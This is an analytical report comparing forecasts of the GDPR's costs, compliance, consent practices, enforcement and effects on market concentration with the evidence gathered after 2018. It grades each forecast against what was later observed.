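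Some of the corrections were reasonable. The Commission had assumed that a small firm required to appoint a data protection officer would need only four hours of outside help a year, with existing staff doing the rest at no cost. Christensen and colleagues assumed 100 hours. For record-keeping, they added half the time of a €50,000 employee at each small or medium-sized firm that did not already keep proper documentation. They estimated that officers and documentation would cost €1.7 billion a year across the five industries they studied, compared with €9.8 million for officers in the Commission's assessment.

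Other corrections overstated the costs. The list of tasks behind the 100 hours includes two to three weeks for investigating a data breach, but only 7 percent of the small firms in the Commission's consultation had ever had one. The economists also assumed that firms would receive between 50 and 5,000 requests a year, depending on their size, from people who wanted their data moved or deleted. In the consultation, 54 percent of firms had never received a request from a person to see their data. Making the right free and better known would increase the number of requests, but hardly to those levels for a typical shop or hotel.

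The figure also includes lost revenue, which is not a compliance cost. To estimate the cost of the limits on profiling, Christensen and colleagues used a survey by the Direct Marketing Association, a British trade body whose members would have had to change how they advertise. Of the companies polled, 22 percent put the likely cost at an average of just over £76,000. From this the economists assumed that a fifth of affected firms would lose €94,000 each, mostly in revenue from targeted advertising. They defended their total as closer than the Commission's to what businesses believed, citing the same survey's estimate of £47 billion for the UK. Because that survey was one of their inputs, its agreement with their total is only weak evidence for it.

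### Most firms could not estimate their costs

The ICO commissioned the consultancy London Economics to survey businesses. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Report Highlights Uncertainty on Cost of Data Protection Reform*, 87 percent of the 506 firms surveyed could not estimate what the new law would cost them, leaving about 66 that could, and 82 percent could not say what they were already spending on data protection. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO survey* reports that a few large organisations skewed the averages. It cites an estimate of £500,000 for new systems at a company that provides data services to retailers, and one of £6 million at a global data company for bringing old records up to the draft law's standard of consent.

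*General Data Protection Regulation impact on UK businesses*, by the law firm CMS, reports that 40 percent of the surveyed firms misunderstood all ten provisions of the draft that the survey covered, and that these firms gave systematically higher cost estimates. This is a problem for any forecast based on asking businesses what a proposed law will cost, including the marketing survey that Christensen and colleagues used.

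Estimates for large companies rose as the deadline approached. In January 2017 the consultancy PwC published a survey of 200 executives at American companies with more than 500 employees, in which 68 percent planned to spend between $1 million and $10 million on GDPR preparations and 9 percent planned to spend more. That November the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the consultancy EY estimated that the world's 500 largest companies would spend $7.8 billion, or about $16 million each. PwC and EY both sell compliance advice, though budgets are better evidence than opinions about a draft of the law. Checking these estimates would require knowing what the same companies actually spent, which few disclose.

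Shortly before the GDPR began to apply, the Federation of Small Businesses, a British lobby group, published a much lower estimate for small firms. Its report *Data Ready* put the average cost of compliance at about £1,030 per business, even though the group had reason to stress the burden.

### Provisions that changed before adoption

All the forecasts from 2012 and 2013 were based on a draft that was stricter than the law the EU adopted in 2016. The draft gave firms 24 hours to report a breach, compared with 72 in the final law, and had no exemption for breaches unlikely to put anyone at risk. It also required a data protection officer at every company with 250 or more employees, and at smaller ones whose core business involved regular monitoring of people. As the consultancy Data Protection People explains, the final text replaced the size threshold with a test of what the organisation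 does. Public authorities still need an officer, but a company needs one only if its core activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale.

These two changes affect the British forecast most, because data protection officers and breach reports made up £250 million of the £370 million in costs. The draft also required "explicit" consent wherever a firm relied on consent, whereas the final text requires it mainly for sensitive data. The £6 million estimate was for meeting the draft's stricter rule.

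The right to see one's own data for free survived, however, so the ministry's forecast of more requests still applies. In July 2017 the British government assessed the bill that would fit the GDPR into UK law. *Data Protection Bill 2017/18* (2017), from DCMS, the department then responsible, estimated only the savings from national exemptions, at about £6 million over ten years. It gave no new estimate of the cost of the GDPR itself.

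### What the GDPR has cost since 2018

The best quantitative evidence comes from firms' behaviour rather than their accounts. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones by difference-in-differences. It found that the GDPR led European firms to store 26 percent less data and do 15 percent less computing.

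The economists then worked out what increase in the cost of data would explain this pattern. Firms need data and computing together, so they tend to cut both when either becomes more expensive, but a larger cut in storage than in computing suggests that data became more expensive. After estimating how easily firms can substitute one for the other, the economists concluded that the GDPR acted like an average increase of 20 percent in the cost of data. The method captures only costs that rise with the amount of data a firm holds. It misses fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary or a lawyer's review of contracts, and it does not give an amount in euros to compare with the forecasts.

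Interviews and surveys cover more of those fixed costs, though less precisely. Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2021) interviewed 14 executives at six companies in the UK and Ireland for *It may be a pain in the backside but*. The executives reported higher costs and more bureaucracy, and said that dissatisfied customers and former employees used requests for their data to retaliate. They also described benefits, such as modernised systems and cleaner customer databases. The paper cites a Deloitte survey, conducted six months after the GDPR took effect, in which 70 percent of organisations had increased their compliance staff.

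Decarolis and Firullo (2025), in *Unlocking growth*, interviewed industry experts and found that the largest and most persistent cost was interpreting the law and turning it into procedures. Technology, such as storage and consent-management software, cost less. Amazon funded the study and most of the experts worked in the digital sector, so it may overstate the burden on an average firm. The finding that interpretation costs the most is still plausible, because the GDPR sets out broad principles and leaves firms to decide how they apply to each new product. Decarolis and Firullo also note that many common complaints, such as those about cookie banners, arise mainly from the older ePrivacy Directive, so firms may be attributing some of that law's costs to the GDPR.

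### Whether anyone measured the savings

In 2012 the Commission promised to run regular surveys of the time and money that firms spent complying with the laws of other member states. Buckley and colleagues point out that its first evaluation of the GDPR, published in June 2020, concluded that the law had generally met its objectives but listed differences between member states among the remaining problems. They found no equivalent review from a business perspective, and no data from after 2018 to support the benefits that others had projected. Meanwhile, the academic literature had cited the Commission's forecast of €2.3 billion as a possible benefit of the GDPR.

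The available evidence counts against the forecast. The predicted saving required national differences to disappear, but in 2025 Decarolis and Firullo still described conflicting interpretations by national regulators as a significant cost for multinational firms. *Who regulates the regulators* (2020), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, concluded that businesses' costs had been much greater than the Commission expected. Some of the smaller saving probably did occur, since firms no longer have to register routine data processing with regulators.

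| Forecast | Predicted | Observed | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, January 2012 | Net administrative saving of €2.3 billion a year, EU | Not measured | None | Untestable |
| Commission, January 2012 | 1,000 extra breach reports a year, EU | About 10,500 extra in the UK alone in the first year | Under 0.1 | Right direction but wrong size |
| Ministry of Justice, November 2012 | Net cost of £100 million to £360 million a year, UK | A net cost, of unknown size | None | Accurate on direction, untestable on size |
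| Christensen and colleagues, February 2013 | €3,000 to €7,200 a year per small or medium-sized firm, EU | About €1,170 per small firm, UK | 2.6 to 6.2 | Right direction but wrong size |

The figure for breach reports is based on counting three-quarters of the ICO's 14,000 first-year reports as new, because the number of reports had roughly quadrupled. The ratio for Christensen and colleagues is provisional because the £1,030 figure comes from a period when many small firms had not finished preparing, and it covers only very small businesses in one country. If the £1,030 was a one-off cost, the overestimate was larger.

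The ministry came closest because it counted the main kinds of cost and got the direction right, but its total was probably too low. If only 350,000 of the UK's more than five million businesses had each spent £1,030 in the same year, their spending would have reached the top of its range, even without counting any large company. The Commission's forecast cannot be tested as a narrow claim about administrative costs, but anyone who took it to mean that businesses would save money overall was misled.

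None of the three forecasts included the cost that Decarolis and Firullo found to be the largest, which was continuing legal advice on what the GDPR means. No article of the GDPR requires firms to get this advice, and the Commission and Christensen et al. estimated costs one duty at a time. The ministry's main items were also particular duties.

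## How firms and users responded to the GDPR

Companies spent money on lawyers, staff and new systems to comply with the GDPR by 25 May 2018. In the year before, several organisations forecast how many companies would meet the deadline.

### Forecasts of who would be ready

Gartner (2017), a technology advisory firm, predicted in May 2017 that more than half of the companies affected by the GDPR would not fully comply with it at the end of 2018.

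*The Race to GDPR* (Ponemon Institute, 2018), the full report on the McDermott survey of April 2018, covers about 1,000 people at companies in the US and Europe. Ten percent expected their company to comply before the deadline, 42 percent at the deadline and 40 percent later, while 8 percent did not know. Only 26 percent rated their confidence of meeting the deadline at 7 or more out of 10, so at least half of those who expected to comply on time rated theirs below 7. Almost half of all respondents did not know where to begin.

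Other surveys gave different results. MarTech's *Are most companies ready for GDPR?* (2018) compared four published the same week and found no consensus. Its heading for the McDermott survey put the share of companies that would be ready at 60 percent, which counts everyone who answered "don't know" as ready. In the *ISACA GDPR Readiness Survey* (2018), from an association of IT auditors and security staff, 52 percent of companies expected to comply by the end of 2018, and 31 percent could not give a date.

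McDermott and Ponemon repeated their survey a year later and added China and Japan. According to McDermott Will & Emery, 29 percent of Chinese respondents and 32 percent of Japanese respondents said their companies fully complied, more than 10 percent below the Western figure. The Western figure was therefore probably in the 40s, lower than the 52 percent who had expected to be ready on time. Chiavetta reports that Schreiber expected compliance work to continue for another couple of years.

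Gartner's forecast looks accurate, since most companies in 2019 did not claim full compliance. It was also an easy forecast to get right. Hoofnagle and colleagues thought that most companies would never comply perfectly and that European regulators rarely expect them to. Reported compliance is higher when surveys ask about a looser standard. About 18 months after the deadline, two researchers asked Polish public offices about "general" compliance. Around 80 percent of districts said they complied, though 23 percent of municipal offices said they could not comply.

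All of these figures come from organisations assessing themselves. Outsiders cannot easily inspect a company's records, so the closest thing to a large independent audit comes from researchers who inspected companies' websites.

### Longer privacy policies

Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared old and new versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies from popular websites in each EU country and a second set of websites from around the world. They retrieved the earlier versions from the Internet Archive. The updated study covers policies up to May 2019. More than 45 percent of the policies changed between March and July 2018, so the GDPR deadline had an effect.

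The average EU privacy policy grew by 35 percent in words, and the average policy in the worldwide set by 25 percent. The difference understates the GDPR's effect, because the worldwide set included some European sites and many other companies that had to comply. Policies also covered more of what the law requires. In the EU set, for instance, coverage of how long a company keeps data improved by 52 percent.

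The researchers then used software to test the policies against seven requirements taken from the ICO's guidance. On average across the requirements, 15.1 percent of EU policies improved and 10.3 percent got worse. Compared with their earlier versions, 25.2 percent of EU policies described data practices more specifically and 22.7 percent less specifically. Some companies had covered more data practices by writing in vaguer terms.

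The GDPR also requires "clear and plain language". In a user study with 470 participants, the share who found EU policies attractive rose from 47.7 to 51.1 percent, but they judged screenshots by appearance, without reading them. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate test of 300 popular websites, in which almost 97 percent of policies scored below the recommended level for readability.

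Li and colleagues wrote the broadest review of this kind of evidence. Their first search, for empirical studies of EU data protection law published between 1995 and March 2022, returned 380 papers. They found little or no work that measured the GDPR against its stated objectives. Researchers had mostly studied what is easy to collect, such as privacy policies, consent notices and people's requests to see their data. They had seldom looked at security or at companies' internal impact assessments, so less is known about what companies do with data than about what their websites display.

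### Five predictions from early 2019

Hoofnagle and his co-authors made some of the most specific predictions about how companies would behave. A European Union research grant paid for part of their work, and they declared no conflict of interest. They last checked their web links on 16 January 2019, almost eight months after the GDPR began to apply, so some of their predictions describe changes they could already see.

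One early forecast was that the GDPR would lead to many more breach notices, because its definition of a breach is much wider than the American definitions it was compared with. DLA Piper's *GDPR Data Breach Survey* (2019) counted more than 59,000 notices in the first eight months, for breaches ranging from serious incidents to emails sent to the wrong person. The firm's later surveys, starting with *GDPR data breach survey* (2020), give daily averages.

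| Period | Notices a day |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 to January 2019 | 247 |
| Year to January 2020 | 278 |
| Year to January 2021 | 331 |
| Year to January 2024 | 335 |
| Year to January 2025 | 363 |
| Year to January 2026 | 443 |

The averages are approximate, because some countries publish no figures and DLA Piper extrapolates for others that supply only part of a year. They have clearly risen, but the GDPR does not explain all of the increase. DLA Piper suggests that the latest jump of 22 percent may come from more cyberattacks, more media attention and newer EU laws that also require companies to report incidents. Some breaches may also have gone unreported during the slower growth before that. In its previous survey, the firm suggested that companies had become warier of reporting because a notice can lead to investigations, fines and claims for compensation. In the 2019 McDermott survey,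 almost half of the companies had suffered a breach that they had to report, but only 39 percent of American and 45 percent of European companies had reported one.

The paper also predicted, more boldly, that notifying breaches would be the main "punishment" companies experienced and would hurt more than fines. This is plausible. Organisations file about 162,000 notices a year (443 a day), and regulators impose about €1.2 billion a year in fines, so notices cost more than fines if the average notice costs more than €7,400. The European Commission assumed €20,000 in 2012, but a misdirected email must cost far less.

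The forecasters were less accurate about the timing of large fines. They correctly expected the first fines to fall far short of nine figures. The 277 early penalties in one study that Li and colleagues describe ranged from €90 to €50 million. But the forecasters thought regulators might need decades to build the cases for larger fines, and Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, three years after the law began to apply.

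Under the GDPR, a company that hires another to handle personal data must choose a competent supplier and bind it by contract, and the supplier needs permission before it subcontracts. One forecast was that large companies would spread the GDPR to a "fantastic number" of suppliers in this way. Li and colleagues cite a study of 13 cloud providers, which found that their contracts had changed in line with the GDPR and offered tools to help customers comply. The prediction was accurate, although the law made these contracts compulsory and the forecast partly described what had already happened.

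Supervising a supplier is harder than signing a contract with it, and some firms have failed to supervise theirs properly. In 2025 the German federal regulator fined a telecoms company €15 million, partly for failing to supervise and audit the firms that handled data on its behalf. In another case, a supplier announced at the end of 2019 that it would delete a company's data the next day, but confirmed the deletion only in early 2023, after a data breach. A Dresden court decided that the company should have insisted on written confirmation and, if necessary, inspected the supplier's premises. Regulators have also started to punish suppliers. In March 2025 the ICO fined a supplier for the first time, ordering Advanced, a software company that served the National Health Service, to pay £3.07 million for poor security.

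Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company can't treat silence as consent, must let people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and must be able to prove that they gave it. The authors concluded that consent would often be impractical. They reported that many lawyers were telling clients to rely instead on "legitimate interests", a ground that allows a company to use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the person's interests.

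Li and colleagues cite a study of the 500 most popular websites in each member state, 6,579 in all. After the GDPR took effect, 62.1 percent of these sites displayed a consent notice, 16 percentage points more than in January 2018. Another team found that 49 percent of the top 1,000 websites no longer set long-lasting cookies for EU users without their consent. Cookies are small files that a website stores in the browser, and advertisers use them to recognise people from one site to the next.

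Most notices did not meet the legal standard, however. The main studies, all of them in the review by Li and colleagues, used different tests:

- Nouwens and colleagues looked at the 10,000 most popular UK websites for notices built with the five leading consent tools. Only 11.8 percent met minimal legal requirements, and half had no button to reject everything.
- Soe and colleagues inspected 300 notices on news sites by hand and found that 297 used dark patterns, which are designs that push people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.
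- Matte and colleagues examined 560 websites in detail, and 54 percent failed to meet the GDPR's requirements. In a wider crawl of 22,949 sites, 141 had recorded consent before the user had chosen anything.

These studies date from the GDPR's first few years, so they can't show whether notices have improved since.

The prediction was therefore right about the law, since few websites obtained valid consent, but wrong about what websites would do.

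One forecast was that the GDPR would favour companies that people know and use over the advertising firms that track them from behind the scenes. An experiment by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid on 33,629 households served by a telecoms company supports this. Under GDPR-style requests, consent to profiling by the company rose from 53 to 64 percent, and consent to the use of data about the household's services rose from 4.3 to 27.6 percent. Consent to location tracking and tracking by third parties reached only 4.7 percent. People seem much more willing to trust a company they already pay than firms they have never heard of. The experiment covered consent at a single company and does not show whether advertising and tracking firms lost business.

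The paper also suggested that the burdens on tracking firms could be a "blessing" for news publishers, which had come to depend on those firms. The 297 news sites with manipulative notices were still pressing their readers to accept tracking.

The paper predicted a long contest between regulators and large platforms, in which Google, Facebook and similar companies would adopt practices that looked acceptable and then dispute the details for years. Amazon's case fits this description. Luxembourg's administrative court rejected its appeal against the 2021 fine in March 2025, almost four years after the fine was issued, and the company was reportedly considering a further appeal.

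The dispute about take-it-or-leave-it consent has lasted even longer. On the day the GDPR took effect, a group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems filed complaints against Google, Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook for forcing users to agree. By 2025 the dispute had shifted to "consent or pay", in which users either accept tracking or buy a subscription. That year an Austrian court ruled that the newspaper Der Standard had not obtained valid consent with this model, while the ICO welcomed a similar offer from Meta.

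| Prediction by Hoofnagle and colleagues, early 2019 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Many more breach notices | From 247 a day in the first months to 443 in the latest year | Accurate |
| First fines far below nine figures, and larger ones perhaps decades away | Early fines of up to €50 million, then €746 million in 2021 | Accurate on the first fines, wrong on the wait |
| Suppliers take on duties by contract | Cloud providers rewrote their contracts | Accurate |
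| Consent often too demanding to rely on | Consent notices on most popular websites, few of them valid | Accurate on the law, wrong on what websites did |
| Advantage for firms that deal directly with consumers | Far more consent to a firm's own profiling than to tracking by others | Accurate for consent |
| Long contest with large platforms | Appeals and disputes about consent continued in 2025 | Accurate |

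### Why consent banners spread

According to Hoofnagle et al., the people who drafted the GDPR realised that if weak consent could justify any use of data, the law would produce more "I agree" buttons that nobody reads. To prevent this, they made weak consent legally invalid, but these buttons still became more common.

The ePrivacy Directive, which the EU adopted in 2002 and amended in 2009, requires websites to get users' consent before placing tracking cookies. The GDPR left that rule in force, so websites with advertising trackers had to ask for consent or stop tracking, and couldn't follow the lawyers' advice to switch to legitimate interests.

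The GDPR set a stricter standard for consent, which applied to cookies from May 2018 because the ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law. Websites could no longer rely on a notice saying that anyone who kept browsing had agreed. They had to ask users, get an answer and keep proof of it, and the maximum fine was now large enough to worry about. Software companies sold ready-made banners that asked for consent and stored the reply, so a banner became a cheap and visible way for a website to show that it had done something about the GDPR.

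Websites that earn money from targeted advertising also have a strong reason to design consent notices so that people agree. In an experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, removing the option to refuse from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Utz and colleagues tested designs on more than 80,000 users and found that the position of the notice, highlighted buttons and pre-selected options all affected how users responded. A smaller experiment with 150 students found that highlighting a button had almost no effect, but the larger test is better evidence because it took place on a real website.

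Consent rates can differ greatly depending on whether users are asked a fair question or a loaded one. Fewer than one in twenty telecoms customers agreed to third-party tracking when their provider asked. At Der Standard, where users who refused had to pay, nearly everyone agreed, and the Austrian court treated that rate as a sign of pressure. A newspaper and a telecoms company are not directly comparable, but a publisher that expected an honest banner to produce a consent rate as low as the telecoms provider's would have little reason to build one.

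A manipulative banner is worth building only if the regulator is unlikely to act. Regulators had to handle every complaint they received, as well as approve codes of conduct, advise governments and review breach notices, and Hoofnagle and his co-authors expected these duties to keep most of them from enforcing aggressively. Interviews with ICO case officers, cited by Li and colleagues, confirm that a shortage of resources affected the office's priorities and made it prefer cooperation to confrontation. Users could not check compliance themselves, because a banner doesn't show whether a website has respected a refusal. Websites therefore still benefited from legally invalid consent, since they could go on collecting data until somebody challenged them.

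### Who foresaw the banners

Hoofnagle and his co-authors came closest to describing the outcome. They wrote that many consent requests probably broke the law and that companies would settle on "superficially acceptable practices". They also noted that tracking cookies needed consent under the ePrivacy rules. But most popular European websites already had banners when they wrote, so they deserve less credit than if they had written this in 2016.

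The cost forecasts of 2012 and 2013 were little help here because they estimated what firms would spend on complying with each duty, not how many firms would ask for consent poorly and keep tracking users.

Evidence for a better forecast was available at the time. Borghi and colleagues had examined 200 popular British shopping websites under the consent rules that preceded the GDPR. They found that 69 percent had some means of obtaining consent, but only 16.2 percent genuinely sought it. Linden and colleagues note that earlier US privacy laws for health care and finance had led to more privacy policies, which were more detailed and harder to read. A forecaster who expected the GDPR to produce the same reaction on a larger scale would have predicted the banners and longer policies quite well.

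## Predicted and actual effects of the GDPR on competition, investment and growth

Consent banners, legal advice and supplier contracts cost money, and some companies could afford them more easily than others. Between 2011 and 2013, economists made three predictions about how privacy rules would affect whole markets. A Brussels think tank forecast a fall in GDP, Christensen and colleagues simulated how many firms would disappear, and three academics argued on theoretical grounds that consent rules would help large companies at the expense of small ones.

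### A fall in GDP of up to 3.9 percent

The largest of these forecasts came in March 2013 from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), which wrote it for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. *The Economic Importance of Getting Data Protection Right* (Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, 2013) used GTAP 8, a standard general equilibrium model of world trade. Such models treat the economy as linked markets in which prices adjust until supply matches demand. The economists made services more expensive to supply, let the model's prices adjust again and compared the results with the original ones.

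Much depended on how the GDPR would affect transfers of personal data out of the EU. Companies could already send data to countries such as the United States under standard contracts with clauses approved in advance by the EU, or under binding corporate rules, which a multinational adopts for transfers between its own subsidiaries. ECIPE modelled three cases, each adding to the one before.

| Case | Assumption | Change in EU GDP |
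|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs only | EU firms and American exporters pay to comply, and both transfer methods remain valid | −0.4% to −0.7% |
| Transfers blocked | Standard contracts and binding corporate rules also lose their validity | −0.8% to −1.3% |
| Right to be forgotten | Firms must also delete all of a person's data on request | −1.5% to −3.9% |

In the mildest scenario, extending the rules to American exporters raised their prices by less than 0.6 percent and had no further effect on EU GDP. The whole loss came from compliance costs inside the EU, which the economists based mainly on estimates by the European Commission and the British government.

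In the model of blocked transfers, foreign suppliers had to process data in Europe, at a cost 25 to 35 percent higher than in the United States. The price rise in each industry was this extra cost multiplied by the share of data processing in the industry's inputs. For transport services that share was set at 58 percent, so prices in the model rose by 14 to 20 percent. The share seems implausibly high for an industry that also needs vehicles, fuel and drivers, and a lower one would have reduced the price rise in proportion.

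The estimate for the right to be forgotten had the weakest basis. Bauer and colleagues started from an estimate that the right could cost a company serving retailers £110,000 and a global data processor up to £500,000. They multiplied both figures by the EU's 82,000 data processors to get £9 billion to £41 billion, which they reported as euros without converting it. The upper figure would be right only if every processor in the EU paid as much as a global one. They then entered the right into their model as a loss of productivity, which added between €85 billion and €311 billion to the annual loss for consumers, roughly eight or nine times the cost they had started from.

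Bauer and colleagues called their results uncertain and cited the EU's network security agency, which considered full implementation of the right "technically impossible". They also accepted that common rules might save firms money and make consumers more confident. They left both effects out because the study was about trade, so the model included only costs and could only produce a loss.

They wrote that the loss would apply "year to year" and subtracted it from the EU's forecast growth in both 2013 and 2014. But their model compared an economy with and without the law, so it gave one lasting drop in the level of GDP. Taking 1.3 percentage points off growth every year would leave GDP more than 6 percent lower after five years, which the model did not predict.

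### The forecast and the adopted law

The EU kept both standard contracts and binding corporate rules when it adopted the GDPR, so the condition behind ECIPE's forecast of 0.8 to 1.3 percent was never met. A month before ECIPE published, Christensen and colleagues noted that the draft already included an article on approving binding corporate rules, which they counted as a saving of €50,000 for a firm that used it. ECIPE had assumed that the final law would not include these mechanisms, because the European Parliament was still debating amendments.

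Transfers did become harder in other ways. In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, a scheme under which American companies promised to follow EU privacy principles, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement. Meta's record fine was also for transfers. Still, companies could keep using contracts to transfer data, and *GDPR: What Economic Impact?* (2025), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, points out that the GDPR does not require anyone to keep data in Europe. ECIPE's blocked-transfer scenario amounts to such a requirement for most of the world.

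The EU enacted a narrower right to be forgotten than the one ECIPE modelled. People can demand deletion only on certain grounds, and a company can refuse if, for example, another law requires it to keep the records. Schreiber said that few of the requests his firm saw concerned deletion, which also suggests that the costs were modest.

The adopted law combined valid contracts with a right to be forgotten, and none of ECIPE's cases has that combination. The closest approximation adds the extra loss from that right to the mildest case, which gives a loss of 1.1 to 3.3 percent of GDP. This assumes that the effects can be added together, and it still relies on the weak estimate of what deletion would cost.

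### Fewer firms and fewer jobs

Christensen and colleagues put their estimates of compliance costs (compared with later evidence in an earlier section) into a different kind of model, where firms enter a market only if they expect enough profit to cover the cost of entry. In this model, compliance raises costs and lowers expected profit, so fewer firms enter. The remaining firms face less competition and charge higher margins. Employment rises at first, because firms need people to manage data, and falls once firms start to leave.

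The economists treated a data protection officer as a fixed cost, the same for a firm with few records as for one with many. Fixed costs reduced the number of firms most, so the worst-hit industry was the one in which most firms would need an officer. This was "real estate, renting and business activities", a broad statistical category covering about 23 million workers in 2007.

| Industry | Firms after two years | Firms after five years | Jobs after five years |
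|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, renting and business activities | −1.9% | −5.0% | −124,000 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | −0.6% | −2.6% | −133,000 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 0.0% | −1.6% | −32,000 |
| Transport, storage and communication | −0.1% | −1.3% | −34,000 |

Christensen and colleagues simulated a total loss of about 323,000 jobs. When they halved the assumed costs, the losses also roughly halved, to 2.6 percent of firms in the worst-hit industry and 167,000 jobs, so they are nearly proportional to the assumed costs. For the worst-hit industry, the model assumed €7,200 a year per firm, about six times what small British firms reported. Dividing the simulated loss by six would leave a fall of less than 1 percent in the number of firms in that industry. The final law also required fewer firms to appoint a data protection officer, which removed part of the fixed cost.

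The five years ended in May 2023, after a pandemic that closed many hotels, restaurants and shops. No study has separated the GDPR's effect on the number of firms in these industries from the effects of other events.

### A theory of why consent favours large firms

*Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) is the most theoretical of the three forecasts. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker acknowledged no sponsor. They finished the working paper four months before the Commission proposed the GDPR, so it concerns consent rules in general, including those the EU already had.

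The model has two firms. A generalist, such as a large news site, covers all of a consumer's interests fairly well. A specialist, such as a celebrity gossip site, covers a small share of them better. Both earn more per user if they can use personal data, for instance to target advertising. The law then requires each firm to ask for consent, which takes the consumer some time and annoys them. This burden is the same for both firms, however much of the consumer's attention each gets.

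Suppose the specialist covers a fifth of a consumer's interests with quality 15, and the generalist covers all of them with quality 10. Adding the specialist improves a fifth of the consumer's reading by 5, a gain of 1. Giving up the generalist would leave four-fifths of the consumer's interests unserved, a loss of 8. If the inconvenience of consenting is 3 on the same scale, consumers will agree to the generalist's request but not the specialist's, so the specialist has to operate without their data.

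Suppose a user's full attention brings in revenue of 1 without data and 2 with it. The law then cuts the specialist's revenue from 0.4 to 0.2 per user. If entering the market costs 0.3 per user, the specialist would enter without the law but not with it. The generalist then gets all of the user's attention at no cost to itself, and its revenue rises from 1.6 to 2 per user.

Campbell and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest for free services funded by advertising, because these cannot cut their price to make up for the nuisance of giving consent. They conclude in the abstract of the version published in 2015 that small and new firms suffer most.

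The economists considered the possibility that, if large firms benefit from holding more data, a law that limits data might help small ones, but they rejected it. They did not predict the size or date of the effect, and the cost of consent in their model is hard to measure.

### Suppliers to websites

The most detailed test of market concentration covers the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like French users, and recorded which outside suppliers each site contacted on each visit.

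The average site used 14.5 suppliers before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 and about 12.5 a week later, a fall of roughly 15 percent. Three-quarters of the drop happened within two days of that date, which makes another cause unlikely. Sites mostly kept the biggest suppliers. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one of them, 98.9 percent kept Google.

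The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 percent, and by 25 percent among advertising suppliers. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase, since concentration among the other suppliers fell by 6 percent. Both companies lost customers, but they gained share because their rivals lost more.

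By the end of 2018, sites were again using as many suppliers as before the GDPR, and overall concentration had returned to its old level. Only advertising remained clearly affected, with 6.3 percent fewer suppliers per site and a concentration index 6.3 percent higher. Johnson and colleagues trusted their one-week figures much more than their six-month ones because they had no clean comparison group, as the GDPR also covers foreign websites that target Europeans. Supplier use had been growing by about 6 percent a year, so it may still have been lower than it would have been without the law. The rebound may also partly reflect the fact that regulators had fined none of these sites or suppliers by then.

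This evidence supports Campbell and colleagues' prediction that concentration would rise, but not their explanation that consent would cause it. If consent were the cause, concentration should have risen more at sites that asked for it, but the index rose by 25 points both at sites with consent software and at sites without it. Johnson and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,000 popular sites in which no site named its suppliers on the first consent screen, so users had little chance to favour familiar names. The websites chose the large suppliers, perhaps for better products or lower legal risk.

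However, unlike the firms in Campbell and colleagues' theory, these suppliers do not usually deal with the public. The telecoms experiment described earlier is closer to the theory. In that experiment, customers agreed to their own provider's use of data far more readily than to tracking by others.

### Visits to websites and the supply of apps

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites in 24 industries. Weekly visits were 4.9 percent lower three months after the GDPR took effect and 10 percent lower after 18 months, and the decline deepened as regulators began to enforce the law. The smallest sites lost the most, although nearly a quarter of all sites gained visitors. Concentration among websites rose most in the first three to nine months, according to *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021), and was still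 higher after a year and a half.

Other studies differ on how much this harmed publishers. Decarolis and Firullo cite a study by Goldberg and co-authors that found 11.7 percent less web traffic and 13.3 percent less online sales revenue. Some of the missing traffic may be people who still visited but refused tracking, since analytics software can miss them. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) describes a comparison in which EU publishers cut cookie tracking by 27.4 percent, yet offered as much content and kept their users as engaged as American publishers did.

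The main study of mobile apps, Janssen et al. (2022), found a marked fall in the number of available apps in the year or so after May 2018, according to Decarolis and Firullo. Many apps left the store and too few new ones replaced them, which Janssen et al. called a lost generation of innovative products. This evidence comes closest to the fall in entry that Christensen et al. and Campbell et al. predicted.

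The CNIL argues that the study partly measured the effects of how Google ran its app store, and that treating a private company's decisions as effects of the law can mislead. This objection weakens the estimate but does not refute it, since Google may have acted partly in response to the GDPR. The objection would still matter a great deal to a forecaster, because nobody could have predicted Google's store policy from the text of the regulation.

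Tracking inside apps seems to have changed less than tracking on websites. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of the UK Google Play store, found no large effect on how trackers were distributed across apps. Decarolis and Firullo cite later work by Jin and co-authors, who found that apps serving the five largest European markets used fewer software components from non-Google suppliers. Concentration may therefore have increased among apps too.

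### Venture capital

Critics of the GDPR had often predicted that it would hold back European technology companies. In November 2018 the American think tank ITIF said this had happened. Its *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) reported a drop of more than 50 percent in venture capital investment since May, citing the first draft of a study by the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman. The number of deals fell by only 18 percent, so most of the drop came from the average deal being about 40 percent smaller. A few very large deals can change that average considerably over six months.

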